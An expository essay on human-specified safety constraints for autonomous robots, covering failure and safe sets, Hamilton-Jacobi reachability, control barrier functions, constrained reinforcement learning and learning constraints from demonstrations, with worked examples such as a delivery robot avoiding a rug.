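# Human-Specified Safety Constraints for Autonomous Agents

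## What people supply when they set safety constraints

A human-specified safety constraint is a rule, set by a person, about which situations or actions an autonomous system must avoid, even if they would help with its task. A machine enforces the rule while the system runs. Engineers use such constraints for robots, road vehicles, aircraft and other systems that move continuously through physical space. One practical advantage is that the software that pursues the task can be large, learned from data and hard to inspect, while the part that enforces the rule stays comparatively simple. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in their tutorial, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, that engineers need not repeat the safety verification every time they change the task software.

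Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish verification, in which engineers check a system against its requirements ("Did we build the system right?"), from validation, in which they check whether it meets its users' needs ("Did we build the right system?"). A proof that a robot never breaks its constraints is verification. It cannot show that somebody chose the right constraints, which is a matter of validation. Every guarantee of this kind therefore assumes that a person can correctly state what the system must avoid.

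### The robot, the rug and the walls

A small delivery robot that carries things between rooms in a house might have to avoid hitting the walls and keep off an expensive rug in the hallway. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) simulates a home robot in much the same scene. Mapping software finds walls easily, but it cannot distinguish the rug from free space by shape alone, because the rug is nearly as flat as the floor around it. The rug is off limits only because its owner does not want it dirtied.

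The robot's controller represents the situation as a state, which is a list of variables. In this example, the state has two numbers for the position on the floor, one for the heading and one for the speed. An action is a command, such as braking or turning at a certain rate. The dynamics are the rule, usually a differential equation, that gives the change in the state for each state and action. The limits of the motors and brakes restrict which actions are available. The task policy is the rule, often learned, that picks actions to complete the task. A task policy that optimizes only for speed will drive over the rug if that is the shortest way to the kitchen. A safety filter is a module between the task policy and the wheels. It passes the policy's action through unless the action risks violating a constraint, in which case it adjusts or replaces the action.

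People who set safety constraints supply more than a list of forbidden places. According to *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a traditional safety filter needs a hand-designed state and dynamics, along with a failure set (the states that count as failure). It also assumes that the robot can observe its full state. The choice of state limits what any constraint can express.

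### Forbidden, allowed and safe states

The intended failure set contains the states that the responsible people would never want the system to enter, whether or not they have said so. The written failure set contains the states that the specification forbids. Santos and colleagues describe the intended set as the failure set "in the human's mind". They observe that the standard methods assume a perfect specification from the start, which amounts to treating the two sets as one.

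The allowed set contains every state outside the written failure set. A robot 60 cm from a wall is in the allowed set whether it is parked or driving at the wall at full speed, because it has not yet hit anything.

The safe set is smaller than the allowed set because it contains only the allowed states from which the system can stay allowed forever, given its dynamics and actuator limits. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) works out the difference for a robot moving in a straight line towards a wall. If its speed is v and its strongest braking is a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so a state with less distance than that is allowed but not safe. If the delivery robot can brake at 0.5 m/s², it needs 1 m to stop from 1 m/s and 25 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s. When it is 60 cm from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, it has not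 yet broken a constraint, but it can no longer avoid a crash.

These doomed states and the failure set together form the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which no available action can prevent failure. The safe set is everything outside the tube. As with braking, a steering error can make failure unavoidable before it happens. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues describe a car whose steering angle doesn't match the bend for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may already be impossible to keep it there.

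The term "safe set" has two meanings in this literature. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) and *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) use it for the allowed set, which the designer prescribes. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, reserves it for sets in which a controller can keep the system, as do Derajić and Hobbs and colleagues. Hobbs and colleagues also use it for smaller sets of that kind and have a separate name for the largest one.

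| Work | Name for the allowed set | Name for the states where the system can remain allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Derajić | constraint set | safe set; the largest is the maximal safe set |
| Hobbs and colleagues | constraint set or allowable set | safe set; the largest is the viability kernel |
| Kim | instantaneously safe states | safe set or controlled-invariant set |
| Mootz and colleagues | safe set | forward invariant set |

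This difference affects what a person can be asked to supply. To supply the allowed set, the owner of the house has to know what she would mind, such as wheels on the rug or dents in the wall, and she can point to the places. Supplying the safe set would require her to know how hard the robot brakes and how tightly it turns at each speed, and then to work out the consequences for every combination of position, heading and speed. Derajić derives the boundary by hand for the two-variable braking example but uses computation for realistic robots. Even with computers this is difficult. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the computation needed to find the largest safe set grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

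People watching a machine form a rough idea of its safe set, which may not match the real one. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) modelled a human supervisor as someone who predicts the robots' motion with a possibly inaccurate mental model and intervenes when a robot seems about to become unsafe. They estimated this mental safe set from the moments at which supervisors intervened, and had robots stay within the estimate. In their user study, supervisors made significantly fewer needless interventions than with a baseline safety controller (p = 0.0328). This is consistent with the idea that people's sense of danger differs from what the robots' true dynamics imply. The model also assumes that supervisors never overestimate a robot's agility, which may not hold for people watching an unfamiliar machine.

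### When a guarantee covers what people want

A written failure set can leave out states that it should forbid (omissions) or include states that it need not forbid (excesses). If the owner marks the rug as a rectangle and forgets the fringe, the fringe is an omission. If she draws the rectangle 30 cm too wide, the extra strip of floor is an excess.

Suppose H is the set of failure states people intend to rule out and W is the set they write down. Successful enforcement guarantees that the system never enters W. If W contains all of H, the system also stays out of H. If W omits a state in H, the guarantee does not cover that state, and the task policy may enter it if doing so helps with the task. The filter still keeps the system away from an omitted state if that state happens to lie in the backward reachable tube of W. For example, suppose W includes hitting a wall but not hitting a fragile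 vase 20 cm in front of it. The filter keeps a fast robot away from the vase because the robot could not stop before the wall, but a slow robot can still knock the vase over.

Forbidding more than necessary leaves the guarantee intact but makes the robot less useful. If the extra strip beside the rug reaches the opposite wall, the robot cannot get to the kitchen. The owner could guarantee containment by forbidding the whole floor, but she also has to leave the robot enough floor to do its job.

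### Four claims inside one assumption

"The specification is correct" bundles together four claims, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

1. The state contains the variables that matter.
2. The boundary of the written failure set runs in the right place.
3. The system can in fact stay on the allowed side of that boundary.
4. The specification stays right as places, people and tasks change.

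**Variables.** Suppose the owner also wants the robot to keep off wet floor, but the state lists only position, heading and speed. Wet and dry floor at the same spot then give the same state, so any set of forbidden states forbids both or neither. The owner cannot forbid only the wet floor, however carefully she draws the boundary of the set.

Constraints that people write by hand tend to avoid this problem by staying with geometry. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) says that experts typically write the failure set as a distance, which suits collisions, while a liquid spill is much harder to express in traditional state spaces. A neural network can instead learn the state from camera images, but the learned state can also leave out a quantity that the constraint depends on, and there is no list of variables to check for the omission.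 Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, call such missing quantities "unknown unknowns". They had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a constraint that the wax must not exceed 72°C, and trained one safety filter on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images together. Across 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed 85% of the time. Wax looks different as it melts, so the colour images did carry some information about temperature, and the researchers could improve a colour-only robot by using infrared during training, though this would not work for a variable that left no trace in the colour images.

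Mootz and colleagues generalize the argument to filters that receive only a compressed description of the world. Such a filter gives the same verdict for every physical state that shares a description, so a sound verdict has to be correct for the worst of those states. They construct a system in which a hidden variable grows without limit while the description never changes. The filter reports "safe" throughout, and no monitor that receives only the description and the actions can detect the failure, because a safe run looks identical. They also show that a missing variable is tolerable if it can reduce safety only by a bounded amount, since a margin of that size covers it. For example, if water could at most double the robot's stopping distance, the designer could double the distance to walls everywhere and accept a larger margin than necessary on dry floor. This would protect the walls,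 but it would not keep the robot off the wet floor if the owner wanted that.

**Boundary.** Even with the right variables, someone has to choose the thresholds. A robot's position is usually the position of one point, such as its centre, so a rule that keeps the centre of a 40 cm wide robot off the rug still lets almost half its body hang over the edge. Derajić describes the two usual fixes, which are to require a minimum distance from that point or to measure distance from the robot's whole footprint. Other thresholds depend less on geometry. In a second experiment, in which the arm poured rice from a bottle, Kim and colleagues counted a spill only when more than five grains had visibly left the bottle. That threshold is sensible for an experiment, but choosing it means accepting up to five spilled grains.

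An owner may describe the rug and the walls perfectly and still ask for something the robot cannot do. Hobbs and colleagues state that there is generally no control law, within the limits of the actuators, that keeps a system inside the whole allowed set. In his tutorial, Kim criticises safety proofs that assume a suitable controller exists and then conclude that the system is safe. His extreme example is a vehicle that starts at a wall and moves towards it at the speed of light, which counts as safe under that assumption even though it immediately goes through the wall. The problem does not arise for a machine that can stop instantly, provided the obstacles don't move, and Kim warns that some published demonstrations of safety use only such models.

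The home robot is a milder case. In simulation, Santos and colleagues gave it a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s and a maximum turning rate of one radian per second. Without disturbances, the tightest circle it can drive is 20 cm across. Once it has driven straight into a long dead-end strip of allowed floor narrower than that, it cannot stop, reverse or turn round, so it is bound to leave the allowed floor even though it has not yet broken a constraint. An owner marking out a rug is unlikely to think of this and should not have to, so someone else has to check for it.

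**Change.** A specification is written for certain conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains this domain as the conditions and behavioural assumptions under which the system can be expected to operate safely. *Safety with Agency* (2025) counts the failure set as a core part of the domain and likens the whole to a "social contract" between the robot's operator, the public and policymakers. In a house, a specification goes out of date quickly. If the owner moves the rug from the hallway to the living room, the unchanged specification still covers the old rectangle in the hallway, which is now an excess, and leaves out the rug's new place, which is an omission. Some constraints come and go within a day. Santos and colleagues mention a workout area that a cleaning robot should avoid only while someone is exercising. A new task can also bring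 back the problem of missing variables. A robot that carried parcels yesterday and carries soup today needs a state that includes information about the soup.

### Four views of the assumption

Researchers and engineers have responded to this assumption in four ways. Some think people can write the constraints and a machine can work out the safe set and enforce it. Others think the system should learn its constraints from examples of human judgement, such as demonstrations of the task. A third view is that people should add constraints while the system runs, for instance by telling a robot to keep off the rug. The fourth is that every written specification is incomplete, so designers should plan for omissions they have not found.

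## The view that people can write the constraints and a machine can enforce them

People who hold this view point out that a prohibition can be much shorter than a goal. Telling a delivery robot how to do its job well means weighing speed, battery life, noise and politeness against one another, whereas a rule against hitting the walls only has to specify where the walls are. Wabersich and colleagues give the small example of an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at its base has to keep upright. Their safety specification requires only that the rod stay within 0.3 radians (about 17°) of upright and swing no faster than 0.6 radians per second.

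Prohibitions can also carry over from one task to another. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued that a description of how to assemble widgets may be little use for assembling doodads, but a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

An auditor can check whether a machine obeyed a prohibition without understanding how the machine works, because a recording of the run shows whether it entered a forbidden state. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues trace this notion of safety to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness, where safety means that bad things do not happen and liveness means that good things eventually do. A breach of safety happens at a definite moment, so a recording can capture it, but a recording that stops after an hour cannot show that a good thing would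 never have happened.

The last argument for this view is that a filter constrains any task policy, including one that nobody understands. Wabersich and colleagues tried to break the limits on their pendulum by sending its filters six seconds of commands that switched between full torque in one direction and the other. The filters kept the rod within the limits. The filters did not depend on where the commands came from, so the same method applies to a neural network or a person with a joystick.

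Three mechanisms put this view into practice, and they differ in what they need from people.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set directly by solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation. People first write the failure set as a margin function ℓ, which assigns a number to each state. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), a negative margin means failure and a margin of zero is still allowed. For a wall, ℓ can be the distance to the wall. Engineers then specify the dynamics, the limits of the actuators and the limits of the disturbance, which is any influence on the motion that the controller does not choose, such as wind or a slope in the floor.

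The method then treats the future as a game between two players. The controller chooses commands to keep the margin as large as possible, while the disturbance acts to make it as small as possible. Because the method assumes the worst disturbance within the limits, its answer holds for every disturbance within them. The game also needs a timing rule, and in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) the disturbance may react to commands up to the present moment but cannot anticipate later ones.

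The outcome of the game is the value function V. For each starting state x, it gives the smallest margin that the system will ever have if both players do their best:

V(x) = min over disturbances, max over commands, min over times t ≥ 0, of ℓ(x(t))

States with V(x) ≥ 0 make up the safe set, and states with V(x) < 0 make up the backward reachable tube. Some versions define the tube only for a fixed time horizon, as *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) does. A state outside a ten-second tube could therefore still lead to an unavoidable crash in the eleventh second. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) avoids this by using the function V converges to as the horizon grows.

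For a robot driving straight at a wall without disturbances, the value function is V = p − v²/(2a), where p is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and a is the strongest braking. The term v²/(2a) is the stopping distance. A robot that can brake at 1 m/s² must be at least 2 m from the wall when it moves at 2 m/s, and at least 0.5 m away at 1 m/s. If it is 3 m away and moving at 2 m/s, V is 1 m, which is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop.

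Now suppose the floor may slope enough to cancel up to 0.2 m/s² of the braking. In the worst case the robot brakes at only 0.8 m/s², and its stopping distance at 2 m/s rises from 2 m to 2.5 m. Someone has to choose that limit. If it is too low, the guarantee fails on a steeper floor, and if it is too high, the robot avoids places it could safely use. With a limit of 1 m/s², no state in which the robot is moving towards the wall would count as safe.

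Once V has been computed, the filter in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* allows the task policy's action if the next state has V ≥ 0 even under the worst disturbance. Otherwise, it applies the action of a separate safety policy, which aims to keep V as high as possible. Wabersich and colleagues call a filter that waits until V reaches zero "least restrictive", since it intervenes only at the last moment. In practice, the filter intervened slightly earlier, at V = 0.02, because a computer can only approximate V.

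They calculated V for the pendulum on a grid of 101 by 201 points, which took about a minute on an ordinary laptop. With six variables, a grid of 100 points per variable would have a trillion points. For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate V, with one network learning the controller's side of the game and another the disturbance's. If the approximation overestimates how safe a state is, the filter can allow an action that leads to a crash.

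### Control barrier functions

With a control barrier function, engineers do not have to solve the game. They supply a function h of the state that is zero or positive on a set where they want the system to stay, and the filter limits how quickly h may fall. Ames and colleagues trace the idea to a theorem that Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s. It implies that a system stays inside such a set if h never decreases at the boundary. Control barrier functions extend the condition to the whole set:

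ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes when the system is in state x and takes action u. The function α is zero at zero and increases with h. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where the constant γ is called the gain. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. The allowed rate of fall shrinks as the system approaches the boundary, where h must not fall at all.

At each moment, the filter minimises ‖u − u_task‖² over the actions u that satisfy the inequality above, which keeps u as close as possible to u_task, the action the task policy requested.

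The braking robot shows how this works. Take h = p − v²/(2a), the same expression as before. If the robot moves towards the wall at speed v while braking at rate b, then h falls at the rate v(1 − b/a). With γ = 1 per second, the inequality becomes v(1 − b/a) ≤ h. At 2 m/s with a = 1 m/s², the filter behaves as follows:

| Distance to the wall | h | Least braking the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
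| 4 m | 2 m | none, but the robot may not speed up |
| 3 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| 2.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.75 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 m | 1 m/s², the full strength of the brakes |

At 3 m, the filter brakes at 0.5 m/s² if the task policy commands no braking, and makes no change if the policy already commands 0.6 m/s². The robot can always brake hard enough, because full braking stops h from falling.

Ames and colleagues use the same expression to keep a small wheeled robot in its lane. Their h is half the width of the lane, minus the robot's distance from the centre line, minus a v²/(2a) term for its sideways speed when it is drifting outwards. They also describe a filter that kept a rebuilt Segway, a two-wheeled machine that falls over without constant correction, within 15° of upright. The Segway's ordinary controller could issue any command, and the filter changed the motor voltage as little as possible.

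The filter minimizes its change to the command only for the present moment. Wabersich and colleagues calculated that an ideal pendulum filter with all the commands in advance would override the policy for the first 1.8 seconds and then let every later command through. A real filter has no access to future commands, and theirs kept intervening during the six seconds of hostile commands. In the same comparison, the barrier function changed the torque more smoothly than the Hamilton-Jacobi filter, but its safe set was smaller, so it also excluded states from which the pendulum could have recovered.

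Finding a suitable h is the hard part. In *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023) say that this "is not trivial" for arbitrary dynamics, and that limits on the actuators make it harder. Their methods for noisy systems need people to supply more numbers, including bounds on the disturbance and on the error in the measured state. If the robot's estimate of its distance to a wall can be off by 5 cm, for instance, the filter has to treat the wall as 5 cm closer.

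Ames and colleagues describe one way to build h, which starts from an emergency manoeuvre the engineer already has, such as hard braking or a swerve. For each state, h is the smallest margin the system would have while carrying out that manoeuvre from there. For the braking robot, this again gives p − v²/(2a). The result depends on the manoeuvre, so if the engineer considers only braking, the filter will rule out states from which the robot could have steered clear.

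### Candidate and valid barrier functions

Kim argues that engineers often write down a function h without checking that the machine can satisfy the inequality. He calls h a candidate barrier function if it is zero or positive only at states in the allowed set. For h to be a valid barrier function, the machine must also have at least one available action that satisfies the inequality in each of those states. An engineer can easily draw a candidate from the geometry of a room, but needs the machine's dynamics and actuator limits to prove it valid.

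For the braking robot, the obvious candidate is h = p, the distance to the wall. Its rate of change is −v. Braking changes the speed over time, but it doesn't instantly change how fast the distance shrinks, so the inequality contains no action for the filter to adjust. Engineers have constructions that include braking in the inequality, but they still have to check that the brakes are strong enough.

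Ames and colleagues state this condition openly. The simplest version of their filter assumes that the actuators have no limits, and they treat limited actuators separately. Kim says the problem arises when people cite the theorem for a machine with limited brakes and skip the check. He calls this a recurring pattern but does not count the papers that follow it, so his tutorial does not show how common the error is.

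His simulations show how much the check can matter. He placed ten round obstacles in a 10 m by 10 m square and ran 100 random trials for each setting, with a robot that could accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s². One controller only required the robot to be clear of obstacles two time steps (0.02 seconds) ahead. It crashed in 87% to 93% of trials, depending on the speed limit, because a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 2 cm in 0.02 seconds but needs 10 cm to stop.

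Kim then gave the same robot a barrier function with two equal gains. With both gains at 1 or 2, the robot never crashed at any speed limit from 1 to 5 m/s. With both at 5, it crashed in 50% to 82% of trials. A high gain lets the robot approach an obstacle quickly and then requires more braking than the robot can produce. The gain isn't part of the description of what is forbidden, so an owner could describe every obstacle perfectly and still get a robot that crashes because an engineer picked 5 instead of 2.

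Kim does not treat the crash-free settings as proven safe either. A crash shows that a barrier function is invalid, but even a million successful trials would not rule out a failure on the next one. He notes that published demonstrations typically use ten to a hundred trials. For small systems, engineers can compute the safe set instead of guessing it. They can also restrict the conditions under which they claim safety. A robot that never exceeds √(2ap), the highest speed at which it could stop before the wall, satisfies the condition that the simple distance rule left out.

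### Why constraints have to be checked together

Even if every constraint passes this check on its own, the machine may be unable to satisfy all of them at once. For example, an aircraft flies level at a fixed height, cannot hover, and has a minimum turning radius of 500 m. It enters a corridor 600 m wide that ends in a wall several kilometres ahead. Either side wall alone is no danger, because the aircraft can fly parallel to it or turn away. The end wall alone is no danger either, as long as the aircraft starts its turn more than 500 m away.

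With all three walls in place, an aircraft inside the corridor and heading for the far end will crash, although it may have minutes left to fly. Turning back takes 1,000 m of width, twice the turning radius, and the corridor is only 600 m wide. Checking the walls in pairs would not reveal the problem, because the aircraft can fly straight on indefinitely if there are only the two side walls, and can turn towards the open side if there are only the end wall and one side wall.

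The same thing happens between aircraft. *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (2019) describes a case with three uncrewed aircraft. Each pair has a valid barrier function, so the first aircraft can avoid either of the others alone, but its limits on speed and turning rate prevent it from avoiding both at once. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) calls the regions where constraints can conflict in this way "leaky corners".

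*SafeSpace* (2026) relies on the fact that if one controller can keep a system inside one safe set, and another can keep it inside a second, the system can stay inside their union. A robot that can brake in some states and swerve in others is safe in all of them, because it needs only one escape. Engineers can therefore add an emergency manoeuvre without undermining the earlier guarantee, whereas a new prohibition may block a manoeuvre on which that guarantee relied.

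Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can handle the corridor if engineers give it all three walls at once. They set ℓ to the distance to the nearest wall, and V comes out negative for an aircraft heading down the corridor. In effect, the computation adds a forbidden zone that nobody specified. Moving vehicles are harder because each one adds variables to the state, and *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* notes that the true safe set for three vehicles is already difficult to compute.

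This weakens the claim that prohibitions are easy to audit. An auditor who checks the rules one at a time can confirm that each is sensible and that a recorded flight broke none of them, but not that the aircraft will be able to obey them all together on a future flight.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number that the designer's software awards at each step. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, and a cost budget d that the designer chooses. Training looks for the policy that solves this problem:

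maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

The r's are the rewards in a run of T steps, the c's are the costs, and E is the average over many runs. Ray and colleagues usually set the cost to 1 at a step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area or touching a fragile object, and to 0 otherwise.

Because the limit applies to an average, it permits individual violations. Ray and colleagues used a budget of 25 for runs of 1,000 steps. A policy that spends 25 steps of every run in a hazardous area stays within that budget. So does a policy that avoids the area for 39 runs and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth there, since the average is still 25. Such a limit may suit wear on a floor, where lighter use on other days offsets a day of heavy wear, but it is a poor way to express a rule against injuring people.

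A budget of zero would in principle rule out violations, since costs of 0 and 1 average to zero only if every cost is 0. But training software must estimate the average from a limited number of runs, and a violation that happens once in a million runs will probably not appear among them. Researchers have also tried other limits. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability of a high total cost, on the average of the worst outcomes, and on the expected cost in each state separately.

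The Lagrangian method, a common way to solve the problem, subtracts the cost, multiplied by a penalty coefficient, from the reward. During training, the software raises the coefficient when the policy exceeds the budget and lowers it when the policy stays below. Kim calls systems that learn from penalties "safety-informed" at best, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

Constrained reinforcement learning gives up an important part of the original case, which is that a filter can constrain any policy. It shapes one policy during training, and nothing checks that policy's actions afterwards unless engineers also add a filter. In return, nobody has to write down the dynamics, which makes the method attractive for machines too complicated for a grid.

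| Mechanism | What people say about safety | What engineers must add | How enforcement works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | failure set, as a margin function ℓ | dynamics, actuator limits, disturbance bounds | a filter replaces actions that would leave the computed safe set |
| Control barrier functions | allowed set | a valid function h inside it, a gain, dynamics, actuator limits, and disturbance bounds for noisy systems | a filter makes the smallest adjustment that satisfies the inequality |
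| Constrained reinforcement learning | cost function and budget | a training environment and a learning algorithm | training favours policies whose average cost is within the budget |

In 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard formalism for safe exploration, which means keeping an agent from doing harm while it learns by trial and error. They wrote that results were hard to compare because papers used different test environments and evaluation methods. So they released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Eighteen of the environments contain hazards, and the layout changes at the start of every run so that the robot cannot memorise a route.

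Their first results showed how much reward the algorithms of the time lost when they had to follow the constraints. They compared each method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained without constraints. Across the eighteen environments, the Lagrangian version of PPO reduced constraint violations above the allowed limit to 2.6% of the unconstrained level, but it collected only 24% of the reward. Another method, Constrained Policy Optimization, collected 78% of the reward but still had 59% of the excess violations. With a simulated four-legged robot, Lagrangian PPO earned essentially no reward, although unconstrained PPO had learned to walk.

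Achiam repeated the proposal in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and recounted what followed. He had presented Constrained Policy Optimization as the first algorithm of its kind to guarantee that the policy would nearly satisfy its constraints at each training step. Tests in Safety Gym showed its limits, which Ray and colleagues attributed to approximation errors. Achiam then turned to Lagrangian methods with a better rule for adjusting the penalty, because the simple rule made costs swing above and below the budget.

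Ray and colleagues also pointed out that standard methods that learn only from fresh experience have to keep running into unsafe events to learn about them, and better tuning would not change this. This does no harm in a simulator, but a robot learning this way in a house would have to break some vases before it learned to avoid breaking them.

### Whether constraints are easier to write than rewards

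Ray and colleagues argue for constraints mainly because it is hard to choose how much to penalise unsafe behaviour relative to the reward for success. Suppose the delivery robot earns one point for each parcel and loses k points each time it drives over the rug. If the short cut saves enough time to deliver more than k extra parcels, the robot learns to take it. The right value of k depends on the layout of the house, the speed of the robot and the number of parcels, and the designer cannot check it before training. The robot learns unsafe behaviour if k is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A constraint lets the owner specify directly how often the robot may cross the rug, and she need not change that limit when she buys a faster robot.

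They add that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which improvement no longer matters. A robot that stays two metres from the vase is not usefully safer than one that stays a metre away. A budget can mark that point, whereas a penalty keeps pushing the robot to reduce its costs further.

Ray and colleagues themselves raise the objection that if people cannot write a reward that captures what they want, there is little reason to expect them to write a correct cost function. Constraints would then only move the problem. In one set of Safety Gym environments, for example, the scene contains a vase, but the cost function doesn't penalize the robot for hitting it. The designers left the penalty out on purpose, but an owner who forgot about her vase would write the same cost function.

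A single budget can also set an exchange rate between different kinds of unsafe events. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues put all unsafe events under one limit and counted each unsafe step as 1, so a policy could touch vases more often if it entered hazardous areas less often. Safety Gym also reports each kind of hazard separately, so a designer can prevent this trade by setting several budgets, but she must then choose a number for each.

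Ray and colleagues reply that researchers can learn cost functions from human data with the same methods they use to learn rewards. They conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer to new tasks. This is plausible for a rule against hitting people, though less so for a rule against touching ornaments, which suits a delivery robot but would stop a dusting robot from doing its job.

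Their benchmark measured how well algorithms satisfied cost functions that the designers had already written, so it did not test the conjecture. They left experiments on transfer to future work. To test whether constraints are easier to write than rewards, researchers would have to ask people to write both for the same tasks and compare the mistakes.

The argument about exchange rates is the stronger part of their case. It gives a specific reason why a constraint is easier to state than a penalty, and it holds even if people are no better at foreseeing what could go wrong. But it doesn't help protect the vase that nobody thought of. The reply on that point is a considerable concession, because if the cost function has to be learned from human data, people are no longer writing the constraints.

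## The view that constraints should be learned from examples of human judgement

People often act safely without being able to write down the rules they follow. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), Kim, Swamy and colleagues give the example of a friend who makes toast in somebody else's kitchen and does not break the plates, although nobody has mentioned plates. They add that an owner could easily forget to give a household robot the same rule, because a human helper would not need it. Other rules are hard to put into numbers. An off-road vehicle should avoid ground that would flip it over, but it is difficult to write a function that identifies such ground. Experts in some fields cannot express their constraints at all, according to Papadopoulos and Vouros in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*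 (2026).

People who hold this view therefore ask the owner for examples instead of rules. The examples can be demonstrations of the task done safely, comparisons between two recorded runs, or labels marking situations as safe or dangerous. An algorithm infers the constraint from them, and a filter or constrained reinforcement learning enforces it as before. The owner no longer has to choose thresholds or remember every hazard, but her examples have to contain enough information for the algorithm to infer the right constraint.

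### Inferring a prohibition from a detour

Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from safe demonstrations. It assumes that the expert wanted to finish the task as efficiently as possible. If the expert did not take a more efficient route that existed, that route probably included something forbidden.

Suppose the owner steers her delivery robot from the front door to the kitchen. The straight route is 4 m long and crosses three squares of floor: one by the coat stand, one with the rug on it, and one by the kitchen door. She takes a 5 m detour that avoids all three. If she wanted the shortest allowed route, at least one of the squares must be forbidden, but seven combinations of forbidden squares would explain the detour. On two later trips, she drives the robot over the square by the coat stand and then the one by the kitchen door. Both must be allowed, so the forbidden square is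 the one with the rug.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It needs the robot's dynamics, its actuator limits and the cost that the expert was minimising, such as the length of the path. It then works as follows:

1. Divide the space into cells and mark every cell that a demonstration passes through as allowed.
2. Generate trajectories that the robot could physically follow between the same start and goal at a lower cost than the demonstration.
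3. Require each of these cheaper trajectories to contain at least one forbidden cell.
4. Search for sets of forbidden cells that meet all the requirements.
5. For each remaining cell, assume that it is allowed and search again. If no solution exists, the cell is guaranteed to be forbidden.

A long alternative trajectory carries little information, because any of its cells could be the forbidden one. The algorithm therefore also creates alternatives by changing short stretches of a demonstration. If an alternative differs from the demonstration at only one point, that point must be forbidden.

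In a small example, Chou and colleagues hid a U-shaped obstacle in a grid of 25 cells, which allows about 33.5 million possible sets of forbidden cells. After four demonstrations, 256 sets were consistent with the cells the expert had crossed. Adding the inferred unsafe trajectories reduced the number to three. More demonstrations could not have separated those three, because no task had a more efficient route that crossed only one of the two uncertain cells.

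They also proved a limit on what safe demonstrations can guarantee. If the robot moves at most Δx between two recorded moments, every state that the demonstrations can prove forbidden lies within Δx of the edge of the failure set. For example, if a rug is 2 m wide and the robot moves 20 cm between recordings, any short cut through the middle of the rug also crosses its outer 20 cm. A ban on that outer strip alone would explain why the owner avoided the short cut, so the demonstrations cannot prove that the middle is forbidden. With continuous recordings, only the edge itself can be proved forbidden.

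An unproven middle does little harm if a complete forbidden ring surrounds it, because the robot would have to cross the ring to get there. But the ring often has gaps. When the goal is to minimise path length, no shortcut touches only one cell beside a long straight edge, so that stretch of the edge stays unproven. In the experiments, the region guaranteed to be forbidden tended to be much smaller than the true forbidden region, so a filter built on it alone would miss many forbidden cells. Chou and colleagues got better results by also assuming that neighbouring cells tend to be alike, but the guarantee does not cover cells filled in this way.

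The inference also depends on how efficient the expert was. If the owner's route may be up to 10% longer than necessary, her 5 m detour still shows that the 4 m route was forbidden, since the best allowed route must be at least 5/1.1 ≈ 4.5 m long. If it may be 30% longer than necessary, the best allowed route could be as short as 3.8 m, so the 4 m route may have been allowed. When Chou and colleagues used human steering from a driving simulator, they treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe if the quantity the driver was assumed to minimize was less than 90% of its value in the demonstration. Between 90% and 100%, the probability they assigned to a trajectory being unsafe fell steadily to zero. They expected a higher error because some trajectories would be mislabelled, and it was higher than in any of their other experiments.

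### One task can teach too many prohibitions

Constraints learned from demonstrations can also be too strict. If two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, no amount of data from that expert can show which is right. Kim, Swamy and colleagues call the problem "ill-posed" for this reason, and say that earlier algorithms often resolved it by forbidding everything the expert had not done.

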